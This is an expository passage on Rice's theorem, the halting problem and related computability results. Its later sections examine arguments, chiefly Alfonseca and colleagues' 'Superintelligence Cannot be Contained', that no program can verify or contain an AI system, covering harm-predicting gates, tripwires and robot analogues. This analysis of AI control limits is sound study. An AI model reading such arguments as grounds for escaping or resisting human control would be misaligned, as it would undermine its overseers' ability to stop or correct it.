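# Rice's theorem and the claim that no program can verify or control all others

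## The argument and the ideas it uses

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. Henry Gordon Rice published it in 1953. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever outputs a negative number. The theorem generalises an older and more famous result, the undecidability of the halting problem, which is the question of whether a program ever stops.

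Both results are pure mathematics and the proofs are sound. People disagree about what follows from them for anyone who wants to keep programs under control. In its shortest form the pessimistic argument runs:

1. To control a program fully, one has to predict what it will do.
2. No algorithm correctly predicts what every program will do.
3. So full control is impossible.

Some writers conclude from Rice's theorem that no tool can check software for correctness. Others conclude that nobody could reliably contain an advanced AI, or that someone running a simulated world could not manage everything its inhabitants might do.

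All the mathematics sits in line 2, and a reader needs only a handful of ideas from the 1930s to follow it.

### Programs that read programs

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a simple kind of computing machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For a given state and scanned symbol, each instruction specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square or stay put, and which state to go into next.

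Turing then wrote each instruction in the table as a string of letters and replaced the letters with digits, which gave every machine its own whole number. One of his examples, a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, has four instructions and a 47-digit number beginning 31332531. Another machine can take this number as input, as it would any other number. Compilers and virus scanners likewise take programs as input.

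Turing next described a universal machine, which can do the work of all the others. Its tape starts with a description of some machine M. At each step, the universal machine looks up which of M's instructions applies and carries it out, and it prints whatever M would have printed. Turing arrived at it by imagining a machine with its own rules written inside it, and then treating those rules as replaceable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), nearly every modern digital computer follows this plan in outline, with a memory that holds both instructions and data and a mechanism that carries out the instructions. Lecture slides from the University of Washington credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with naming the result the "existence of software industry lemma".

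A program, also called a Turing machine, is a finite text that a universal machine can run. Two facts about programs matter for the argument. First, anyone can find out what a program does in its first thousand steps by running it for that long. Second, a programmer can put one program inside another, including a program that analyses programs.

Some programs finish and some never do. A program whose only instruction sends it back to its own start clearly runs forever. It is harder to tell whether a program halts if it goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. This program halts if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false and runs forever if the conjecture is true. A reliable test for halting would therefore settle the conjecture without using any number theory. Waiting cannot replace such a test, because a program that has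 not stopped after a billion steps may stop on the next one.

Running forever is not in itself a defect. Turing wanted machines that print digits without end, which he called "circle-free". The "circular" machines, which print only finitely many digits, were the failures in his scheme. The owner of an operating system or a simulated world may also want it to keep running.

### Decidable and semi-decidable

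Logicians call a yes-or-no problem decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer, whatever the case. For example, it is decidable whether a formula of propositional logic is true under all circumstances, because you can check by writing out its truth table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person working by rote could in principle do this for any formula, but that in practice the tables become unmanageable after a few variables. A problem can therefore be decidable even if solving it would take too long to be practical.

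A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts with "yes" on exactly the yes cases and may run forever on the others. The halting problem is the standard example. An algorithm can run the given program on a universal machine and report "yes" if it stops. If the program never halts, the algorithm never reports anything, and someone waiting for the report never learns that it isn't coming.

Proof in logic works the same way. Turing described a machine that lists all the provable formulas of a standard logical calculus. Every provable formula eventually appears, but if a formula hasn't appeared yet, we can't tell from the list whether it will appear later or is unprovable and never will. The *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem") in Turing's title was the problem of finding an algorithm that could determine whether any given formula is provable. Turing and the American logician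 Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that solves it. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always returns either "halts" or "runs for ever", and it is always right. Anyone who has H can then write this:

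```
program D(x):
    if H(x, x) = "halts" then
        loop for ever
    else
        stop
```

D takes the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program would halt if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it loops for ever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs for ever", so H is wrong in either case. D adds only a few lines to H, so if H were a program, D would be one too, and therefore H cannot exist.

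Mathematicians call this a diagonal proof because it uses the diagonal of a table. The table has a row for every program and a column for every program text, and each cell records whether the program halts or runs for ever when given that text. The diagonal cells record what each program does when given its own text. D does the opposite in every case, so its behaviour differs from each row in at least one place. But D is itself a program, so it must have a row, which is a contradiction.

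Strachey (1965) gives a short version of the proof in a letter to the editor of *The Computer Journal*. Christopher Strachey, a Cambridge computer scientist, had heard a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 but promptly forgot the details. He reconstructs the argument with a routine that calls the tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts.

Strachey mistakenly concluded that the function T, his name for the test, "cannot exist". A reader named H. G. ApSimon objected within the year that every program either terminates or does not, so the function that assigns True to programs that terminate and False to those that do not exists by definition. The computing blogger egdaylight, who retells the exchange, corrects the conclusion in modern terms by saying that the function exists but no program computes it. There is a fact about what each program will do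 on each input, even though halting is undecidable and no single method finds all these facts.

Turing's 1936 proof differs in detail. He knew that he could reverse the diagonal, and called that proof sound, but he worried that it would leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong". He instead used a machine that gets stuck when it reaches its own number. Suppose that a tester can tell whether any given number describes a circle-free machine, one that prints digits for ever. We could then build a machine that applies the tester to each number in turn. Whenever a number passes, the new machine works out and writes down one digit of the sequence that the corresponding machine prints (the first digit for the first number to pass, the second digit for the second, and so on). Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so the new machine is circle-free, and the tester must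 pass it when it reaches its own number. But then it has to work out a digit of its own output, and the instruction for doing so amounts to "work out this digit and write it down". It never gets past that point, so it is not circle-free. This contradiction shows that the tester cannot exist.

Turing then considered whether an algorithm could decide if a given machine ever prints the symbol 0, which looks like a much easier question. He showed that such an algorithm could also be used to find out whether a machine prints 0 infinitely often. The method uses a series of altered copies of the machine. The first copy prints a different symbol in place of its first 0, the second does so for its first two 0s, and so on. A program uses the algorithm to test the original machine and then each copy in turn, and prints a 0 if it finds one that never prints 0. This program prints a 0 exactly when the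 original machine prints only finitely many 0s, so applying the algorithm to the program shows whether the original prints 0 infinitely often. The same method works for the symbol 1. A machine is circle-free exactly when it prints infinitely many 0s or infinitely many 1s, so the algorithm would decide whether a machine is circle-free, which Turing had just proved impossible. The undecidability of one question about programs can thus be used to prove that others are undecidable, and Rice later showed how widely this applies.

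Neither of Turing's problems is quite the halting problem, although *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) lists several textbooks and popular accounts that credit him with it. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) traces the first doubts about this attribution to a 2004 remark by the philosopher Jack Copeland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the problem to the logician Martin Davis, in the early 1950s.

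Halting is therefore semi-decidable but not decidable. If "never halts" were also semi-decidable, one could decide the halting problem by alternating steps of the two searches until one of them stopped and gave the answer. So no algorithm can reliably confirm that a program never halts, even if it has unlimited time and need not answer for programs that do halt. People who worry about dangerous programs mostly want this kind of confirmation, that a program will never do a certain thing.

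### From "no Turing machine" to "no machine"

Strictly, these proofs are about Turing machines. The Church-Turing thesis, which Church and Turing proposed independently in the 1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can do anything a person could do by following a finite list of exact instructions with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. If the thesis is true, a proof that no Turing machine solves a problem also proves that no algorithm does.

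The thesis is not a theorem, because one side of it is an informal idea. Turing later wrote of a close relative of the thesis that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". There is still good evidence for the thesis, because logicians have proposed many very different definitions of computability and every one of them picks out the same class of functions. Turing noted in 1936 that he could write "general process" in place of "machine" only if his definition of "computable" was justified. As Tamburrini (1998) puts it in *Turing machines*, results about Turing machines become absolute limits on computing agents through the thesis.

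The original Church-Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate. The claim that no machine of any kind could predict every program requires a stronger thesis about physics, that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, treats this stronger thesis as unsettled and describes a scheme by István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest that would violate it. A computer on Earth simulates a program for as long as the program runs, and sends a signal if it halts. Meanwhile, an observer flies into a slowly rotating black hole, where clocks on Earth run faster and faster relative to the observer's, so that an endless computation on Earth fits into, for example, one hour of the observer's time. If no signal arrives within that hour, the program never halts. Nobody has shown that such a device is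 physically realistic, and the article reports no evidence that physical processes in the actual universe go beyond what Turing machines can compute.

The gap hardly matters for software and AI systems on ordinary chips, since those chips can't compute anything a Turing machine couldn't. It matters more for the simulator, because nobody inside a simulated world knows the laws of physics outside it.

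### Four questions to ask

So line 2 of the argument is true, at least for any computer people know how to build. The answers to four questions determine whether line 3 follows for a particular piece of software, AI system or simulated world.

1. **Is it about all programs or one?** Turing's proof rules out a single tester that is right about every program. It does not rule out an engineer establishing what one particular program does, and if the program's only instruction is "stop", the engineer will not need long.

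2. **Must the verdict be exact?** H had to return "halts" or "runs for ever", and be right each time. A tester that may also return "cannot tell" does not fall into the trap: run on D, it can return "cannot tell" and make no mistake.

3. **Is the machine unbounded?** A Turing machine never runs out of tape or time. As De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, explains, the point of this idealisation is that no function should count as uncomputable merely because somebody ran short of memory. But the programs under test get the same unlimited tape, and no program on a real computer has it.

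4. **Does control require prediction?** Line 1 is not a theorem of computability theory or of anything else. Someone with a hand on the power switch can stop a program without knowing what it would have done next.

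## Stating and proving Rice's theorem

Turing needed a separate construction for each question about programs, one for whether a program prints digits forever and another for whether it ever prints a 0. Rice found a single argument that covers a whole family of questions. To use his theorem, or to judge someone else's use of it, we need to know exactly which questions belong to that family.

### The statement

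Rice (1953) stated the theorem in terms of sets of numbers in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If a program's inputs and outputs are whole numbers, all the outputs it can produce form a set. A program that doubles its input produces the set of even numbers, and a program that never halts produces the empty set. Logicians call such sets recursively enumerable. Rice asked when an algorithm could determine from a program whether its set has a given property, such as containing the number 5. He proved that this is possible only if all recursively enumerable sets have the property or none do.

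The modern version, stated below, is about partial functions, which carry more information than sets of outputs because they also record which output belongs to which input.

> **Rice's theorem.** If a property of programs is semantic and non-trivial, no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the program has it.

Two programs compute the same partial function when they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there. A property is semantic if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Let φ_p be the partial function that program p computes, and let S be a set of programs such that φ_p = φ_q implies that p and q are both in S or both outside it. By Rice's theorem, S is decidable only if it is empty or contains every program.

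Many authors use "extensional" for "semantic". *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) states the theorem in those terms and gives a general form that applies to models of computation other than Turing machines. It then uses the general form to prove the same result for a formal model of recurrent neural networks, which feed their own state back in at each step. Changing the programming language therefore does not avoid the theorem, as long as the new language can still express everything a Turing machine can do.

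### The proof from the halting problem

Suppose a program V decides a non-trivial semantic property. Given the text of any program, V halts and returns "yes" if the program has the property and "no" if it doesn't. The proof uses V to build a program that solves the halting problem. Since no such program exists, V cannot exist either.

1. Let N be a program that loops for ever on every input. It computes the nowhere-defined function, the partial function with no outputs at all. Assume for now that N lacks the property.

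2. The property is non-trivial, so some program has it. Pick one and call it G.

3. Take any program M and any input w. To find out whether M halts on w, write this program:

```
program Q(x):
    run M on w
    return G(x)
```

4. If M halts on w, then Q gets past its first line whatever x is, and returns what G returns. Q therefore computes the same partial function as G, and since the property is semantic, Q has it.

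5. If M runs for ever on w, then Q never reaches its second line, whatever x is. Q therefore computes the same partial function as N, and so lacks the property.

6. Run V on the text of Q. It returns "yes" if M halts on w and "no" if M does not.

If N has the property instead, the proof uses the opposite property, which a program has when it lacks the original. The opposite property is also semantic and non-trivial, N lacks it, and swapping V's verdicts decides it. Steps 2 to 6 then work as before.

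We only have to write Q, by pasting together the texts of M, w and G. We never have to run it, which matters because Q may never stop. Q ignores M's output and goes on to run G only if M halts on w.

Steps 4 and 5 of the proof require the property to be semantic. The text of Q differs from the text of G because Q begins with all of M. If the property could depend on how a program is written, V could correctly return "yes" for G and "no" for Q, and the proof would fail.

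### Two worked cases

For example, the property "returns 0 on input 7" is semantic because it depends only on a program's output for a given input. N lacks it because N never returns anything. G can be the program that returns 0 on every input. Q runs M on w and then returns 0, so it returns 0 on input 7 exactly when M halts on w.

The question can be hard even though it concerns only one input and one output. Let M be the Goldbach program, which halts at the first even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Then Q returns 0 on input 7 exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false, so answering the question for Q would settle the conjecture.

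If the property is "never outputs the forbidden string F", then N has it, because N outputs nothing. The proof therefore uses the opposite property, "outputs F on some input", and G can be the program that always outputs F. Q runs M on w and then outputs F, so it outputs F exactly when M halts on w.

This case is worse than the one about input 7, because certifying Q as harmless means confirming that M runs for ever, and "never halts" is not even semi-decidable. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* states the theorem in a stronger form: every non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard to decide as the halting problem or as its opposite. Which of the two applies depends on whether the do-nothing program N has the property. If N has it and some other program lacks it, no general method can confirm that a program has the property. Rice had already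 proved this for sets of outputs in 1953, as a corollary. Most of the requirements people want to impose on dangerous programs are of this sort, because N, which does no harm, satisfies them.

### A proof with a program that uses its own text

Another proof relies on a theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, rather than on the halting problem. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of a short paper, without drawing attention to it.

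Let f(e, x) be any computable partial function of a program text e and an input x. Kleene's recursion theorem states that some program z computes f(z, x) on every input x. This means a programmer can write a program as though its own complete text were available to it. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, presents this as an extra instruction called GetSelf, then shows that an ordinary Turing machine does not need it.

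It is not obvious that this should be possible. A program cannot simply contain its own full text in quotation marks, because the program would then be longer than the text it quotes. Kleene's way out was to have the program rebuild its text from a part. Write S(p, y) for the text that results from taking a two-input program p and fixing its first input as y, so that running S(p, y) on x gives the same result as running p on y and x. Producing S(p, y) is clerical work that an algorithm can do. Now let e be the program that, on inputs t and x, first works out the text S(t, t) and then computes f(S(t, t), x). Define z as S(e, e). Then:

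```
running z on x  =  running S(e, e) on x
                =  running e on e and x
                =  f(S(e, e), x)
                =  f(z, x)
```

The program z contains the text of e as data, and it recovers its own text by applying S to that data. Moschovakis writes that the proof "has always seemed too short and tricky". He reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found it, Kleene said he had just fiddled around with the substitution.

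With the recursion theorem in hand, Rice's theorem takes a few lines. Suppose again that V decides a semantic, non-trivial property. Pick a program G that has the property and a program B that lacks it, and write:

```
program R(x):
    r = the text of R
    if V(r) = "yes" then
        return B(x)
    else
        return G(x)
```

If V returns "yes" for R, then R computes the same partial function as B, so it lacks the property and V is wrong. If V returns "no", then R computes the same partial function as G, so it has the property and V is wrong again. Therefore V does not exist.

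This argument applies the trick of Turing's halting proof directly to every semantic property. It also gives more than the theorem, because Hadzilacos's proof includes an algorithm for producing z from f. Anyone who has the text of a supposed verifier, along with G and B, can therefore mechanically print a specific program that the verifier gets wrong. If the vendor adds R to a list of exceptions, the patched verifier is a new program V′, and the same procedure prints a new program R′ that V′ gets wrong. If V sometimes fails to halt, the procedure produces a program on which V either errs or never returns a verdict.

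The proof also avoids a minor problem in the halting argument, which splits into two cases according to whether N has the property but gives no way to find out which case holds. Classical mathematicians accept this, but constructive mathematicians accept "P or Q" only with a method for telling which is true. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) deliberately requires two explicitly given programs, one with the property and one without, and never settles whether the nowhere-defined function has it. Constructing R likewise requires only G and B.

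*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) lists three things R must be able to do: run either G or B, decide which of them to run, and obtain its own text. R uses V to make the decision, so it must contain the whole verifier and have enough time and memory to run it. This is always possible on a Turing machine.

The recursion theorem also implies a limit on control: no algorithm that takes any program and returns an edited one can change what every program does. Given such an algorithm, let f(e, x) be the result of running the edited version of program e on input x. The theorem then gives a program z that computes the same partial function before and after editing.

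### Which properties the theorem covers

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which are those a program cannot gain or lose when it is rewritten to give the same outputs on the same inputs. The theorem applies to a semantic property if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

| Property of a program | Semantic? | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a loop | No | Yes | Read the text |
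| Halts within 1,000 steps on input 0 | No | Yes | Run it for 1,000 steps |
| Gives at most one output for each input | Yes, but trivial | Yes | Every program has it |
| Returns 0 on input 7 | Yes | No | Rice's theorem |
| Halts on every input | Yes | No | Rice's theorem |
| Never outputs a forbidden string | Yes | No | Rice's theorem |
| Computes the same function as a fixed program P | Yes | No | Rice's theorem |
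| Runs in polynomial time | No | No | A separate proof, by reduction from halting |
| Is as short as any program for the same function | No | No | A separate proof, by the recursion theorem |
| Reaches line 12 when run on input 0 | No | No | A separate proof, by reduction from halting |

Rice's theorem does not determine whether non-semantic properties, such as those in the table's last three rows, are decidable, so each one needs its own investigation. Some writers mistakenly cite the theorem for these properties, while others mistakenly assume that an algorithm can decide any property that is not semantic.

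Running time is a good example. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n³ + 5. This is not a semantic property, since a programmer can always add an enormous pointless delay to a fast program without changing any of its outputs. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, nonetheless shows that no algorithm can decide it. His construction starts from any machine H, which runs on a blank tape, and builds this one:

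```
program T(x):
    run H for (length of x) + 1 steps
    if H has halted before the last of them then
        loop for ever
    else
        stop
```

If H never halts, T always stops after slightly more steps than the length of its input, which is about as fast as a program that reads its input can be. If H does halt, T loops forever on every input that is long enough. So T runs in polynomial time exactly when H never halts, and a test for polynomial time would solve the halting problem. Gajser proves the same for constant time and exponential time.

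Some questions about running time can be decided by an algorithm, though. A machine can't read past the first five symbols of its input in five steps, so one can check whether it always stops within five steps by trying only short inputs. For single-tape machines, Gajser gives an algorithm that decides whether a machine always stops within Cn + D steps, where n is the length of the input and C and D are any given whole numbers. For well-behaved time bounds on these machines, the boundary between decidable and undecidable is at growth proportional to n log n, which Rice's theorem doesn't imply.

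Hadzilacos gives a neat proof of the row about the shortest program. Suppose an algorithm could list every program for which no shorter program computes the same function. We could then write a program R that gets its own text, goes through the list until it finds a program longer than R, and then behaves exactly like that program. The search succeeds because the list contains arbitrarily long programs. But R computes the same function as the program it found and is shorter, so that program should not have been on the list. This contradiction rules out even a semi-decision procedure.

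"Reaches line 12" stands for anything a program does while running that leaves no trace in its final output, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Strictly, Rice's theorem does not cover such events, but the splicing trick still works. If a simulation of M running on w is placed in front of line 12, the program reaches line 12 exactly when M halts. One can also bring these events under the theorem by treating the complete record of a program's actions as part of its output. Whether a program will take a harmful action is therefore undecidable in general, even though critics are right that Rice's theorem, as worded, concerns only input and output.

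### What a search can find

Some undecidable properties, such as halting, are still semi-decidable. The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes which semantic properties can be semi-decidable.

A partial function g is a finite part of f if g has outputs for only finitely many inputs and agrees with f on all of them. A finite part is in effect a finite list of test results.

> **The Rice–Shapiro theorem.** If a semantic property is semi-decidable, then a computable partial function has it exactly when some finite part of that function has it.

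Rice conjectured a version of this in 1953. He imagined a list of finite sets, which he called a key array, and a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and accepts a program as soon as its outputs include every member of some set on the list. He suspected that no procedure for confirming properties of this kind could be more general.

Both halves of the proof use programs that apply a semi-decision procedure W to their own text. Moschovakis uses the same method to prove a closely related theorem that John Myhill and John Shepherdson published in 1955.

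The first half shows that adding outputs to a function never removes a semi-decidable property. Suppose f has the property and g lacks it, although g agrees with f wherever f has an output. Let R be a program that alternates between two tasks and returns whichever result arrives first. One task computes f(x). The other runs W on the text of R and, if W ever returns "yes", computes g(x). If W never returned "yes", R would compute f, which has the property, so W would have had to return "yes". W therefore does return "yes", but then R computes g, which lacks the property, so W's answer is wrong.

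The other half shows that the property never depends on infinitely many outputs at once. Suppose that f has the property but no finite part of it does. We can write a program R that, on input x, runs W on the text of R for x steps. If W has returned "yes" by then, R loops for ever; otherwise it computes f(x). If W never returned "yes", R would compute f, which has the property, so W would have to return "yes". W therefore returns "yes" after some number of steps n. R then loops on every input from n on, so it computes only a finite part of f. By assumption no finite part has the property, so W is wrong here too.

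We now apply the theorem to the forbidden string F. The property "outputs F on some input" is semi-decidable because a search can run the program for one step on input 0, then for two steps each on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps each on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. Any input that produces F eventually gets enough steps, so the search will find F if the program ever outputs it.

The property "never outputs F" is not semi-decidable. The nowhere-defined function has this property, and it is a finite part of every function because it corresponds to an empty list of test results. If the property were semi-decidable, every program would therefore have it, which is false for a program that just outputs F. A search can find a forbidden output, but no general method can confirm that a program has none, however long the search has run without finding F.

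For some properties, a general search can confirm neither the property nor its opposite. "Halts on every input" is one example, because no finite list of outputs is enough to confirm it. Its opposite, "fails to halt on some input", cannot be confirmed either, because the nowhere-defined function has that property but loses it when extended to give an output for every input. The same holds for "computes the same function as P", unless P never outputs anything, in which case a search can find a difference if there is one.

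For particular programs, an inspector who can read the source code has an advantage over one who can only run the program. But the Rice–Shapiro theorem implies that a fully general method gets no such advantage. It can confirm only the semantic properties that finitely many test results would already guarantee.

### Programs that always halt

Much of the difficulty so far comes from programs that may never stop. Some properties become decidable if we admit only programs guaranteed to halt on every input. For example, we can find out whether such a program returns 0 on input 7 by running it on that input and waiting for the result.

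Even when a program is known to halt on every input, no algorithm can decide in general whether it ever outputs F. For any program M and input w, consider the program that, on input x, runs M on w for x steps, then outputs F if M has halted by then and "ok" if it has not. This program halts on every input, and it outputs F on some input exactly when M halts on w. Deciding whether such a program ever outputs F is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

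Rice proved the general result in the same paper. He found "the same unfortunate situation" for non-trivial properties of the set of outputs when he considered only programs that always halt. He found no improvement for the narrower class of primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin.

Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Tseitin, later worked out what remains decidable for programs that always halt. On Moschovakis's account of their theorem, if a property is decidable for these programs, each of them has a cut-off point, and any other always-halting program with the same outputs up to that point must get the same verdict. A decidable property can therefore depend on what a program does on some finite stretch of inputs, but not on what it does on all inputs, as "never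 outputs F" does.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about a method that must work for every program, and it implies nothing about any single one. Immediately after stating the result informally, Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) attaches a similar caution to the theorem. It uses the functions computable by "intelligent moral machines" as its example of a property one might like to decide.

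No question about a single program can be undecidable in the technical sense. One algorithm always returns "yes" and another always returns "no", and for any given program and property, one of the two returns the correct answer. Finding out which one may be hard, as with the Goldbach program, where it means solving a problem in number theory, but Rice's theorem does not show that the attempt must fail. The same holds for any finite collection of programs, because an algorithm can look up each answer in a table of correct answers.

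The theorem also assumes that V always returns "yes" or "no". A verifier that may also return "unknown" can avoid being wrong about R, just as a halting tester can avoid being wrong about D. A verifier that returns "unknown" for every program is never wrong, but it is useless. A verifier can do much better than that without being perfect, and the theorem puts no limit on how many programs it can classify correctly before it has to return "unknown" for one.

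Finally, both proofs need unlimited time and memory. Q has to run M for as long as M takes, on as much tape as M uses, and R has to run all of V before it does anything else. If V only has to be right about programs that fit within a fixed amount of memory, we can still write Q and R, but they may not fit, and then V doesn't have to be right about them.

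## How the theorem is used to argue that AI cannot be verified or contained

The best-known argument that applies these results to the control of AI is about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no program could reliably keep such a system from harming people. They use the halting problem directly in their main proof, and use Rice's theorem only afterwards, to argue that we might not recognise a superintelligence after someone built one.

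### A gate that predicts harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The second condition is needed because a strategy that blocked every action would satisfy the first.

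The strategy they have in mind consists of two programs. Harm(R, D) returns "yes" if running R on D would harm humans and "no" if it would not. Control uses that verdict as a gate:

```
program Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) = "yes" then
        block R from running on D
    else
        let R run on D
```

They assume for the sake of argument that somebody has defined harm precisely enough to program it, which is generous to the other side. They then build a program for Harm to judge:

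```
program HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

Here T is any Turing machine and I is any input for it. Running T on I only writes symbols on a tape, which hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, because checking whether it blocks HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts on I.

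HaltHarm is the program Q from the proof of Rice's theorem, with a harmful action in place of G. Because the proof builds this program directly, it works even if harm is not a semantic property, just as it does for reaching line 12.

The paper also claims that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate R on D. The proof doesn't use this claim, which isn't true in general. If a program contains no instruction for acting on the world, anyone can tell that it is harmless by reading it.

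### What the proof takes for granted

The proof requires Harm to be right about every program, so a method that fails only on programs like HaltHarm does not count as a solution, even though HaltHarm has no use outside the proof.

The proof also needs T and I to be as large as we like, and HaltHarm to have as much time and memory as T requires. Alfonseca and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express every algorithm, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. Engineers can verify programs from restricted classes with restricted inputs, and have done so for train scheduling, but Alfonseca and colleagues think we can't restrict a superintelligence this way if we want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

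"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" compares the task with finding "busy beavers", the machines that print the most symbols before halting among all machines with a given number of states. The five-state champion runs for 47,176,870 steps. The paper considers it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence is harder than judging machines this small. This is an intuition and not a theorem, since a large program can be easy to judge if its programmers designed it to be. The paper also notes that the busy beaver problem can be solved for any given number of states, although the algorithms must become more complex without limit as the number grows.

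Harm must also always return "yes" or "no" and never be wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues relax this condition in a passage after the 2021 paper's proof. They note that computer scientists have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and say that in the best case we would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is much better than the title suggests. But an error rate is only meaningful for a given range of programs, and the programs people worry about are not a random sample.

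Finally, Control has to decide before R runs. As with the forbidden string F, a search that simulates programs in isolation can find harm of this kind but can never confirm that a program won't cause it. Bostrom's list of control methods, which the paper reproduces, also includes tripwires that shut a system down when it becomes dangerous, but the proof covers only the check made before R runs.

Even with all four conditions in place, the argument from HaltHarm to a superintelligence has a gap. HaltHarm is one fixed program and only its input varies, so the proof shows that no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether this program will do harm. To extend this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes an instruction for harming humans. These assumptions are not enough, because a program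 that simulates whatever machine it receives and then prints "done" can meet both and still be harmless on every input, since it never uses the harmful instruction. The conclusion requires a superintelligence that would, on suitable inputs, run an arbitrary computation and then do harm if the computation finished. A system that carries out any program a user gives it, including harmful ones, would fit this description.

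The claim became more modest between the two versions of the paper. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concluded in the abstract of their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, that containment is impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, which kept the title, they changed this to "total containment". They also added that we can still predict some programs despite the halting problem, though not all, and that their result rules out a single algorithm that solves every instance of the containment problem.

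### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They state the theorem as the claim that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples of such properties.

This leaves out the word "semantic", and without it the claim is false. "Has exactly ten states" is a non-trivial property of Turing machines, and a program can decide it by counting the states. Rice's theorem therefore applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence is a property of the partial function a program computes, and the paper does not argue that it is.

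If Rice's theorem applies to superintelligence, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent. People could still notice that a superintelligence had arrived. If any program that passed some fixed, finite exam counted as superintelligent, the property would be semi-decidable, meaning that an examiner would eventually recognise every program that had it.

### Robots that never stop

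HaltHarm takes one input and either finishes or doesn't, whereas a robot keeps receiving new inputs and responding to them, and is meant to keep running. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves an analogue of Rice's theorem for such machines.

Their robot works in cycles. In each cycle it reads its sensors, carries out a limited number of instructions, and either acts or idles. Over time this produces an endless stream of pairs, each made up of a situation and the robot's response to it. The robot's behaviour is the set of all streams it could produce. A property corresponds to a set of acceptable streams, and a robot has the property if every stream it could produce is in that set.

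Rice's theorem doesn't automatically apply to these robots. One obstacle is that Q isn't a usable robot program. It runs M to the end before doing anything else, so if M never halts, a robot running Q would never complete its first cycle. In the model, a cycle that overruns its limit counts as idling, and the robot moves on to the next one.

A deeper obstacle is that a word-for-word translation of Rice's theorem to robots would be false. For example, the property "idles for the first ten cycles" depends only on a robot's behaviour, and some robots have it while others lack it. But if any sensor signals can occur, the property is decidable, because there are only finitely many sequences of ten inputs and we can simulate the robot on each of them. Each simulation finishes because a robot must respond in every cycle, whereas an ordinary program may never produce its first output.

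Wiedermann and van Leeuwen exclude such cases by considering only properties that they call regular. A regular property meets two requirements:

- If a stream violates the property, it still violates it when we put any finite period of idling in front.
- If a stream of endless idling violates the property, it still violates it when we put any finite period of activity in front.

"Never harms anyone" is regular, since idling beforehand doesn't undo a later harm. "Never stops delivering parcels" is also regular. "Idles for the first ten cycles" fails the requirement about idling, because a robot that acts at once would satisfy the property if it waited ten cycles first. "Delivers at least one parcel" fails the requirement about activity, because a robot can satisfy the property by delivering one parcel and then idling forever.

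The proof spreads the simulation of a Turing machine T over many cycles, with a few steps in each. It then depends on whether a robot that only ever idles has the property:

- If the idle robot has the property, take some robot that lacks it. Build a new robot that idles while it simulates T, and starts to behave like the bad robot if T halts.
- If the idle robot lacks the property, take some robot that has it. Build a new robot that behaves like the good robot while it simulates T, and idles for ever if T halts.

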